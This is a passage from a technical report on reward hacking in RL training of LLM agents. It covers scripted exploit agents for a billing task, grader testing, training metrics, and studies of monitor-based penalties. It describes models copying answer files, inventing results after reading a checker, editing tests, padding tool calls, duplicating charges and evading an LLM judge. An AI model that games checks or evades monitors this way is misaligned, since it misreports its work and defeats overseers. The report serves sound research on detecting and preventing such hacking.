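A builder can catch many of these flaws before training starts by running scripted agents through the environment. A scripted agent is a short program that makes a fixed series of calls, so running it on every task takes very little compute. Five scripts cover the main retry exploits. One repeats the same call, one breaks every call, one resubmits until the checker accepts, one blindly retries every timeout, and one does nothing. None of them should outscore a sixth script, the honest solver, which does the task properly.

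### Five scripted agents in the billing task

The table scores the scripts under a careless reward rule and a repaired one. The first `create_charge` call in an episode always times out after the charge has gone through. The careless rule works as follows:

- The checker gives 1 if it finds at least one 40-dollar charge and a receipt. It also wrongly accepts 5 per cent of submissions that lack them.
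- Every successful call except `finish` earns 0.1.
- After a rejection the agent can call `finish` again, within a limit of 16 steps.
- The training program discards any episode that contains a call it can't parse.

Under the repaired rule, the first `finish` ends the episode. The reward is 1 if the effect ledger shows exactly one charge and one receipt, and 0 otherwise, including in episodes with broken calls.

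| Script | What it does | Careless rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solver | Charges, checks the list, emails the receipt, finishes | 1.2 | 1 |
| Repeats one call | Calls `list_charges` 16 times | 1.6 | 0 |
| Breaks every call | Writes only malformed calls | Discarded | 0 |
| Resubmits until accepted | Calls `finish` up to 16 times without doing the work | 0.56 | 0 |
| Retries blindly | Charges twice, emails the receipt, finishes | 1.2 | 0 |
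| Does nothing | Calls `finish` once | 0.05 | 0 |

Checking only whether a script outscores the honest solver would miss most of the careless rule's flaws, because only the repeating script does. The blind retry ties with the honest solver despite the double charge, so scripts that do harm should score clearly lower than the honest solver. The resubmitting script earns $1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$ for no work, which is less than 1.2 but still a strong incentive for an agent that can't yet solve the task. Scripts that do no work should therefore score 0.

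The honest solver here always succeeds, so when testing the script that breaks its calls, the builder should compare the discarded episode with a failed honest attempt.

The scripts should also run in every hidden world the tool contract allows, because a script that assumes every timed-out call worked would score 1 under the repaired rule here.

A protective harness can hide careless behavior from these tests. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a script with no memory that tried to book every request scored a perfect 1.00 because a gate in the harness refused the bookings the script shouldn't have attempted. A harness that attaches idempotency keys would similarly hide blind retries. The builder should run the scripts with and without such protection to see whether the score reflects the agent's behavior or the harness's safeguards.

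### Near misses and adversarial agents

Even a script that does nothing can pass tasks in well-known benchmarks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent returning empty responses passed 38 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of those tasks ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty transcript also passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks. Benchmarks can avoid this problem. A do-nothing agent passes none of the 397 validation tasks in *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of delegated office work.

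The forbidden requests should stay in the environment because agents need to learn to refuse them. *Navital Gym* (2026), a set of environments for Indian business workflows, keeps them and requires both a decision and a reason code, so an agent that declines without reading the order can't pass. An agent also fails if it takes any extra action, such as issuing a refund twice.

*Navital Gym* also shows the limits of testing with crude scripts. It requires that agents that read nothing solve at most 25 per cent of tasks, but on one public set of tax tasks, a script that read everything and made two careless mistakes scored 80 per cent.

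To catch such near misses, a builder can take the honest solver's actions and spoil them one at a time. *Bank-World* (2026), a banking benchmark, tests its graders with 141 altered actions of this kind. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which generates training tasks for agents that operate computers, turns the idea into an admission rule. A checker $e$ is acceptable only if

$$e(s_0) = 0, \qquad e(s^+) = 1, \qquad e(s_k^-) < 1 \ \text{ for every } k$$

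where $s_0$ is the initial state, $s^+$ a successful final state and each $s_k^-$ a spoiled one. If a checker still fails after two rounds of repair, the developers discard the task. The last condition is too lenient for payments, since a double charge that scored 0.99 would satisfy it. For billing, the spoiled versions should include a second charge, a second receipt, a wrong amount and a charge to the wrong customer, and all of them should score 0.

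Testing graders with deliberately corrupted solutions can reveal flaws that a model trying to cheat does not find. In the latest version of his audit, Rajan corrupted the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks in 780 ways, for example by scaling or shuffling them, and found that five graders accepted clearly wrong results. An agent instructed to cheat had finished four of those five tasks and scored 0 on each.

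Agents also try things that nobody would think to script. In *Gaia2*, an agent trained against the verifier learned to put increasingly complex code into the text of its write calls, which confused the language-model judge into passing them. An adversarial agent can look for such tricks before training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that tried to get full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution. The developers removed every task it managed to hack. Removing tasks is quick, but it discards some that a builder could have repaired, and a policy in training may still find exploits that the adversary missed.

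### What to track during training

Five measures cover most retry exploits. None of them proves anything alone, because ordinary learning can move each one in the same direction.

| Measure | Warning pattern | Likely flaw | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per episode | Rises while exact success stays flat | A reward per call, or free guesses | Harder tasks or more thorough work |
| Share of identical calls | Rises, mostly after calls that succeeded | A bonus for calls, or a judge that mistakes repeats for effort | Waiting for a slow request |
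| Invalid calls, by task difficulty | Rises mainly on hard tasks | The training program discards invalid episodes | Hard tasks use more complicated tools, or the parser has a bug |
| Submissions per success | Rises while the hidden-test score doesn't | Checker errors that the agent can search for | Success on harder tasks that need corrections |
| Episodes that hit the call limit | Rises, mostly among failing attempts | Over-limit episodes don't count, or calls earn reward | Longer attempts at difficult tasks |

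*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces a pattern in the first row to which tool calls the reward covered. The model made very many calls, a lot of them redundant, when the reward covered any call in the episode, but few when it covered only calls in episodes with a correct answer. A high call rate can also persist from an earlier stage of training. After an initial stage that rewarded tool use, the model trained with the full method kept making three to five calls per question in a stage with no such reward.

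Growth in tool calls during training can be healthy. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on coding, terminal and office tasks together. By training step 200, episodes in the feature-development environment had grown from 77 steps to 111, while the model wrote about 35 per cent less text per step. On one of these tasks, an early attempt took 81 steps and passed 6 of 11 tests, while a later one took 106 steps and passed all 11.

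Whether an agent seems to be padding its tool calls also depends on whether they are counted per turn or per episode. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains agents to use computers, calls per turn rose from about 1 to between 1.4 and 1.9 because the agent learned to send several calls at once. Its episodes became 33 to 45 per cent shorter with no loss of performance. At 1.65 calls per turn and 40 per cent fewer turns, the total number of calls would hardly change.

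The builder should log repeated identical calls separately by whether the earlier call succeeded, failed clearly or timed out. A repeat after a success suggests padding, while a repeat after a timeout may be a duplicate charge.

Each component of the reward should also have its own curve, because a plot of the total can hide a collapse in one component. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), when a version of the reward scored only whether each call suited its goal, the process reward climbed late in training while the answer reward collapsed.

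Changes in the task mix can affect all of these measures. Maco-RL's sampler, for example, keeps favoring tasks that the model solves only occasionally. Using a fixed set of test tasks with the same injected faults at every checkpoint rules out the task mix as the cause of a change.

The measures need automatic alerts because a run can fail within a few steps. At step 93 of an earlier Maco-RL run, one office-task episode earned the full reward although the parser rejected 90 calls in 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 office-task episodes in the data contained rejected calls, which affected 94 per cent of turns.

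### How many transcripts to read

Someone also has to read transcripts, since the measures show only what the builder thought to count. If a hack occurs in a share $h$ of episodes, the probability that $n$ random transcripts include at least one example is

$$P = 1 - (1-h)^n$$

If a hack occurs in 0.5 per cent of episodes, the probability that 600 transcripts include at least one example is $1 - 0.995^{600} \approx 0.95$. For a hack that occurs in a fraction $h$ of episodes, a 95 per cent chance of seeing it requires about $3/h$ transcripts, which is 60 for a hack in 5 per cent of episodes and 3,000 for one in 0.1 per cent. A reader who recognizes only four hacks in five needs about 750 transcripts instead of 600.

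An environment can still contain exploits when a review of 600 transcripts finds none. A training run of 200 steps with 256 episodes each produces 51,200 episodes, so a hack that occurs in 0.5 per cent of them is rewarded about 256 times.

The formula also assumes that transcripts are independent, but episodes of the same task are not. Suppose a hack works on one task in 200, and the agent uses it in every episode of that task. If the 600 transcripts are 75 complete groups of eight, each from a different task, the chance of seeing the hack is only $1 - 0.995^{75}$, or 31 per cent. Reading one transcript from each of 600 tasks brings the chance back to 95 per cent.

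Reviewers can find exploits that earn reward with much less reading if they sample from rewarded episodes. In an early Maco-RL run, the agent copied existing solutions in 12.33 per cent of all feature-development episodes, but in 42.84 per cent of those that earned reward. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding an example, a reviewer would need to read 23 random transcripts, or 6 rewarded ones. Exploits that avoid a penalty occur outside the rewarded episodes, so the sample should also include discarded episodes and episodes that hit a limit.

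### Letting a monitor change the reward

A monitor can automate the reading by flagging suspicious episodes, which are then penalized or dropped. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested both options on a 4-billion-parameter model that was learning to solve programming problems. They left a loophole in the environment. The prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, and if the model's code defined a function with that name, that function replaced the real tests. Correct code earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. They trained ten runs of 400 steps for each setup, and without a monitor every run on the standard problems learned the hack.

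The experiments tested two realistic monitors, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a larger language model acting as a judge. In most runs, the model still learned to hack despite a penalty for each flagged answer. Artificial monitors, which gave the correct verdict except for random errors in 10 or 30 per cent of cases, worked as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Random errors contain no pattern for the model to learn, so a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will prevent hacking during training.

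Even random errors leave some incentive to hack. Suppose a monitor is right with probability $a$ and the penalty is $w$ times the reward for a correct answer. For a problem that the model solves honestly with probability $p$, hacking pays better when

$$1 - aw > p - (1-a)w, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - w(2a-1)$$

With 90 per cent accuracy and a penalty equal to the reward, hacking gets more reward on average than trying to solve any problem that the model solves less than 20 per cent of the time. This may partly explain why easier problems helped. On an easier set, the model learned the hack in only 60 per cent of unmonitored runs.

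According to the formula, doubling the penalty removes the incentive on every problem. In the experiments, stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also increased the incentive to evade detection. With a doubled penalty that grew with the monitor's suspicion score, 40 per cent of runs ended up producing only wrong answers.

The methods used to evade the judge were fairly crude. The share of hacks with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5 to 29 per cent, and the share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5 to 21 per cent. In three runs that Wong and colleagues examined, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in the training, fell by 30 to 34 per cent on the same runs, so a second language model is not an independent check.

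Dropping flagged answers had mixed results. With the probe, it stopped the model from shifting its activations to avoid detection, although the model still exploited mistakes the probe had made from the start. With the judge, dropping had no advantage over a penalty. Wong and colleagues recommend dropping flagged answers when using a probe, choosing more capable judges, and setting thresholds low enough to catch most hacks, even if this causes more false alarms. A judge improved along these lines, together with easier problems, cut hacking by 86 percentage points in a biography-writing task. Wong and colleagues still conclude that monitoring can't replace careful environment design.

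The model in these experiments wrote one answer and used no tools, so the results concern monitors in general, not retries. Retry exploits are easier to detect in one respect, because a program can count duplicate charges in the ledger regardless of what the agent writes. A language-model monitor is more useful for choosing which transcripts people should read. If its verdict never affects the reward, training gives the agent no incentive to fool it.

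### How Maco-RL's developers repaired their environments

The copied solutions in Maco-RL came from files left in the coding environments. On one task, the agent used `git show` to retrieve the official fix from the project's history. On others, it copied the missing code from build folders, installation archives or package caches. Zhang and colleagues removed the history that exposed fixes, along with the build files and the spare copies of each project. They also isolated the test files and restored them before scoring, so edits to the tests could no longer affect the result. They don't report how often the agent found a solution after these repairs.

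The office tasks took three attempts to repair. Zhang and colleagues blame a lenient language-model grader, which gave high rewards to episodes full of invalid calls. They changed the grader to credit only successful calls and to ignore claimed actions that had no visible effect. They also added a new safeguard each time they restarted the run.

| Reward failed at | Restarted from | New safeguard |
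|---|---|---|
| Step 97 | Step 70 | Deduct 0.1 for each format error, but never go below zero |
| Step 146 | Step 130 | Halve the token budget and cut the limit from 150 turns to 50 |
| Step 187 | Step 170 | End the episode with zero reward at the first malformed call |

After the last change, training stayed stable through step 270. Each restart kept the earlier safeguards, so we can't tell whether the final rule would have been enough alone. The first penalty was probably weak because it couldn't lower the reward below 0. An episode that was already going to score 0 lost nothing for format errors, and one that would have earned 1 lost nothing more after the tenth error.

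### What to do after finding an exploit

1. Repair the environment, and test the repair by running it. The exploit must now fail and the honest solver must still pass. A model's opinion is no substitute. In Rajan's audit, a language-model judge reported that new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one.

2. Re-score the old episodes with the repaired checker, which shows how much reward the exploit earned and when it began. Rajan reran 873 coding episodes that had passed their tests and gone into another model's training data. In 19.4 per cent, the code behaved differently from the official fix on a case that the task described, and a model's review judged 6.9 per cent to be wrong fixes. For billing, re-scoring requires the stored ledger and not just the final reward. It also works only for changes to the checker. If the repair changes what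 a tool returns, the agent might have acted differently, and the builder needs new episodes.

3. Choose a checkpoint from before the behavior began to grow, going by the re-scored episodes and not by the date someone noticed it. Zhang and colleagues went back 16 to 27 steps from each failure. If the starting model already behaved this way, no checkpoint is clean, and the repaired reward has to train the behavior away.

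4. Retrain from that checkpoint, and remove or re-score any stored episodes that the training program would otherwise use again. Keep the same alerts, and plot the new run against the old one at the same steps.

5. Rerun all the scripted agents before the retraining starts and again after every later change, with the new exploit added as another script. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three models, told to cheat, hacked 409 of 1,860 terminal tasks. They often found several different exploits for one task, so blocking one may leave others open.

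## How far the evidence shows that training and interfaces cause the behaviour

Repairing an environment and retraining will remove an exploit only if the environment caused it. The evidence that environments cause exploits is uneven. Several experiments show that a flawed reward can teach a model to hack, including the chemistry runs, in which only the reward differed. There is also good evidence that interfaces change how trained models behave. Li found that, on late commits and redelivery, the tool's contract explained far more of the variation in duplicates than the choice of model did. But nobody seems to have trained the same model under different retry rules and counted the duplicates. Cursor's broken calls and OpenAI's calculator hacking arose in real training runs, but the evidence for what caused them is each company's own diagnosis.

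### Thirteen finished models on the same tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks, giving them a shell, Python and a folder of files. The tasks included building a data pipeline, searching service logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding a damaged dataset. Unlike the tasks in ImpossibleBench, these can be solved honestly, but they also offer shortcuts. In one log search, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers near the inputs and copied it, which took two tool calls instead of about eight. In a pipeline task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions, saw that it never loads the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file.

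Exploit rates across the 13 models ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8 per cent. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Longer jobs led to more hacking. When Thaman chained tasks so that each one needed the previous result, exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks and jumped at five. The fifth task is also the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so the jump may be due more to the kind of task than to the length of the chain. A comparison with less of this problem used harder versions of the same tasks with the same shortcuts available. Honest solutions then took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for every model, from 0 to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent for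 R1-Zero.

The benchmark's best causal evidence concerns the environment, because Thaman changed it while keeping the models and tasks the same.

| Change to the environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomize file names or intermediate values | 5.2% |
| Verify each step | 4.4% |
| Remove files that the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Grade outside the sandbox, parse strictly and protect the grader's files | 3.8% |
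| All four | 0.8% |

The share of tasks solved fell only slightly, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. The changes mostly removed shortcuts, so the models may have been just as likely to use any that remained. Removing shortcuts is still useful in training, because the agent can't be rewarded for taking them. However, the benchmark doesn't cover duplicate actions, and its harness never reran a failed attempt.

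### What a pair of sibling models can establish

Thaman also compared two models with the same architecture and pretraining data. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek post-trained mainly with supervised fine-tuning, hacked in 0.6 per cent of attempts. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, hacked in 13.9 per cent. The gap must therefore come from post-training.

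Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two models. The stated sample sizes imply about 275 scored attempts per model, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals, 0.1 to 2.6 per cent and 10.0 to 18.5 per cent, are far apart. The breakdown by kind of job is less reliable. Thaman gives V3 rates between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent for each of the four kinds, but with about 70 attempts at each, a single exploit would give a rate of about 1.4 per cent.

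The comparison can't show which part of the later training made the difference. R1-Zero had much more reinforcement learning than V3, but it also lacked V3's supervised examples, which may themselves discourage hacking. The comparison doesn't show whether R1-Zero's training tasks had loopholes, and it covers only one model of each kind, so another run of either recipe might have turned out differently. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational.

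Other companies' models show similar gaps, such as between GPT-4o at 0.9 per cent and o3 at 11.8 per cent, but those models differ in more ways. Reinforcement learning was also part of the two Claude 4.5 models' training, and they never hacked on the standard tasks, so it doesn't always leave a model with a high rate.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) improved on the sibling design by comparing four pairs of open models. In each pair, the developers had made the second model by giving the first reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The study tested the models in eight settings. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In two others, the model has three chances to submit code and gets feedback after each, but one of the tests for the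 code is wrong.

The exploit rate rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 per cent of its starting value. The average rise was 301 per cent in the three coding settings and 43 per cent in the other five. The size of the effect depends on the test and the model. From V3 to R1, a later DeepSeek reasoning model, the rate rose by 56 per cent, whereas Thaman's figure for R1-Zero is 23 times the figure for V3.

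Part of the rise may reflect greater skill, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to hack. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also had no access to the training environments of the leading commercial models they tested, so they can't tell whether those models learned particular exploits or a general style of reasoning that leads to them. When they changed only the reasoning effort of already trained models, all six they tested hacked more at high effort than at low effort. This gives a little support to the idea that the models learned a general style of reasoning, although the error bars overlapped for three of them.

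### Training one model on a flawed reward

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, measured the same models before and after reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid games from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). Each game has a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted, which can differ from the reward the agent receives.

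In the Boat Race game, the agent is supposed to complete laps, but it earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. Before training, every model scored near the minimum on both the reward and a hidden score for the intended task. After training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stepped back and forth over a single arrow, earning a reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Completing laps would have given a hidden score of about 50. This gap between reward and hidden score was absent before training, so reinforcement learning produced it. Stepping back and forth resembles the unnecessary tool calls that a bonus per call encourages.

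However, Çağatan and Zhao didn't train any models on the hidden score, so there is no run with a repaired reward for comparison. Their Island Navigation game shows why such a run matters. Its reward matches the designer's goal, yet models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode. Each step carries a small penalty, so drowning early scored better than wandering without finding the goal. An agent can therefore learn bad behavior from a correct reward if it rarely or never tries the good behavior. Çağatan and Zhao think this also happened in Boat Race, where the models never sampled a complete lap.

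GPT-5-mini fell into the same kind of loop without any training on the game, so an auditor who sees a finished model looping in a test can't infer that a similar reward taught it to loop. The loops also consist of moves on a grid, and Çağatan and Zhao leave it to future work to show that the result transfers to agents with real tools.

### When reinforcement learning produces little hacking

Reinforcement learning on coding tasks doesn't have to produce much hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* reports experiments on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers first trained versions of the model to follow a written constitution, which includes a rule against gaming evaluations. An "assigned-rules" version learned to follow the rules because the constitution says so, and a "value-grounded" version learned a further reason to follow them.

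Both versions then had 50 steps of reinforcement learning on code. In some runs, the tasks came from *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt, 2026) and had known loopholes, such as tests that the model could edit. In the ordinary runs, the models fixed bugs, and the training program restored the original tests before grading. The table shows how often each model then hacked on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks.

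| Model | Before | After ordinary training | After hackable training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 0.5% | 0.5% | 52% |
| Value-grounded rules | Below 6.4% | 6.4% | 13% |
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 3% | Not run | 38% |

On the impossible SWE-bench tasks, ordinary training lowered hacking below its starting rate in both constitution-trained models. But on School of Reward Hacks, a set of mostly non-coding prompts that announce an exploitable scoring rule, the assigned-rules model's hacking rate rose from 23 to 30 per cent after ordinary training.

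The contrast between 0.5 and 52 per cent is strong evidence that the hackable environments mattered for the assigned-rules model. The evidence is weaker for the value-grounded model. Its ordinary run produced hacks on about 13 of 204 tasks and its hackable runs on about 27. Each model also had only one ordinary run. The two kinds of training used different tasks, so the loopholes weren't the only difference. A stricter test would use identical tasks and close the loopholes in half the runs.

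These results are evidence against the view that any amount of reinforcement learning causes hacking. They don't contradict the rise that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found, because the reasoning models in that study may have been trained in environments with loopholes. How far learned hacking spreads to other misbehaviour also varies. A large Anthropic model trained on many hackable environments went on to misbehave much more seriously in simulated tests, while egregious misalignment stayed near zero in the gpt-oss-20b experiments.

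Even deliberate attempts to teach hacking can fail. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. It trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many variations of reinforcement learning, some of which gave the model feedback on a first attempt. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI measured hacking as the score the model received minus the score from a secure checker. In one example run, this gap grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. The gap overstates the hacking because many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed.

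*Countdown-Code* reports a similar dependence on the prompt. Two Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time during training, when the prompt described it, but almost never after the researchers removed the description.

The starting model also affects how often a model exploits problems without being asked. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to find exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B both succeeded about 35 per cent of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS exploited about 25 per cent of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5 per cent.

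A model that seldom tries an exploit should learn it slowly. Each hackable run on gpt-oss-20b had 16,000 episodes (50 steps of 40 tasks, with eight episodes per task). A hack that the model tries in one episode in 10,000 would appear only once or twice in a run, which gives training very little to reinforce. A blind retry is much easier to find, since weaker models such as GPT-5.4 mini already duplicated many writes in LIMBO. EleutherAI's difficulty is therefore weak evidence that agents won't learn careless retries.

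### Repeats that the reward may not explain

Agents also repeat calls for reasons unrelated to reward. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small models on calls that had just failed. After seeing the failure, the models wrote the same call token for token on 19 per cent of items, compared with none before seeing it. They probably copied the call from the transcript, where the harness had added it. An error message can make this slightly worse by naming the tool and argument again.

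Blocking the model from repeating a string that has already failed reduces this copying and requires no extra resources. It would be a bad rule for the billing task, however, because the correct response to a timeout may be to send exactly the same `create_charge` call with the same key.

Repeated calls can also become more common during training even when the reward penalizes them. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter customer-service agent with tools that often failed or returned corrupted data. Any episode with four or more identical calls scored 0. Yet when the team removed the constraint that kept the policy close to the starting model, the repetition rate passed 80 per cent and training collapsed within 30 iterations. The reward is unlikely to have encouraged this, so a rise in repeated calls may come from unstable training as well as from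 a loophole in the reward.

With the constraint in place, training raised the agent's success rate on unseen shop tasks with failing tools from 20.1 to 26.4 per cent. But a timeout in this environment always means that the call didn't run, so retrying can't create a duplicate, and an agent trained there never learns that a timed-out charge may have gone through.

An outcome reward can give negative credit to useful retries. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studied models that solve mathematics problems by running Python. The models were more likely to call the tool again after an error than after a success, and they retried more often in episodes that ended with a wrong answer. Even a retry that worked gets a negative advantage in such an episode.

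The paper derives when this outweighs the positive credit from correct episodes. Let $m^+$ and $m^-$ be the average number of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect episodes. For a group with $M$ turns and $N$ tokens of model output, the total credit on tool calls is

$$C = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\,(m^+ - m^-)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, with each episode counted once per turn. The credit is negative exactly when incorrect episodes contain more tool-call text per turn than correct ones. This can happen even if most episodes are correct.

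Negative credit on retries doesn't necessarily make them rarer, because giving up may be penalised even more. Suppose a group succeeds 70 per cent of the time. After a failed call, retrying leads to success 40 per cent of the time and giving up 10 per cent. Before division by $\sigma$, the average advantage is −0.3 for retrying and −0.6 for giving up, so training still shifts probability toward retrying. In the paper's own run, the share of episodes that used tools stayed roughly steady while fewer of the calls ran successfully. These results don't show whether agents learned to retry less.

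### The experiment that would settle the question

Existing training experiments come close to testing retry rules. Wu and colleagues varied how often tools failed, and *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) simulates errors during training to teach recovery. Mansoor and colleagues changed the retry rule in the interface with a wrapper but did not train a model. The evidence still lacks an experiment that varies the retry rule during training and then measures what the agent has learned.

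The billing task would be enough for a first version. One starting model would train under three rules, with the same tasks, faults and number of updates.

| Retry rule in training | What happens after `create_charge` times out |
|---|---|
| Agent decides | The harness reports the timeout and does nothing else |
| Harness retries blindly | The harness resends the charge up to three times without a key |
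| Harness retries with a key | The harness resends the charge with its original key |

The experiment should test each rule with both the loose checker and the exact one, giving six conditions. Testing with only one checker could miss an effect that appears with the other. In every condition, an effect ledger would count the charges and record the source of each, and the hidden outcome of each timeout would vary between episodes in the same group.

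After training, every model, including the untrained one, takes the same test under all three rules. If the number of duplicates depends only on the rule used in the test, the interface causes them. If models trained under different rules behave differently under the same test rule, training has changed them. For example, a model trained with keyed retries might duplicate charges as soon as it has to work without them, because it never had to learn to check first.

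The test should also count unfinished tasks, since an agent that gives up after every timeout creates no duplicates. RetryBench, from Liu and colleagues, would add a check on whether each retry was justified.

Each condition needs several training runs with different random seeds. If an exploit appears in 60 per cent of runs, as it did on Wong and colleagues' easier problems, there is a 40 per cent chance that it won't appear in a single run, but only about a 1 per cent chance that it won't appear in any of five. Five runs per condition make 30 in total, and detecting a modest difference between conditions would take more. Repeating the experiment with a second family of models would also be worthwhile, given the contrast between Qwen and GPT-OSS.

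Before starting the training runs, the experimenters should measure how often the untrained model retries blindly. If it never does, training may have no blind retries to reinforce, and the rate can't rise if the model already does so every time. A starting rate between 10 and 50 per cent would leave room for it to rise or fall.
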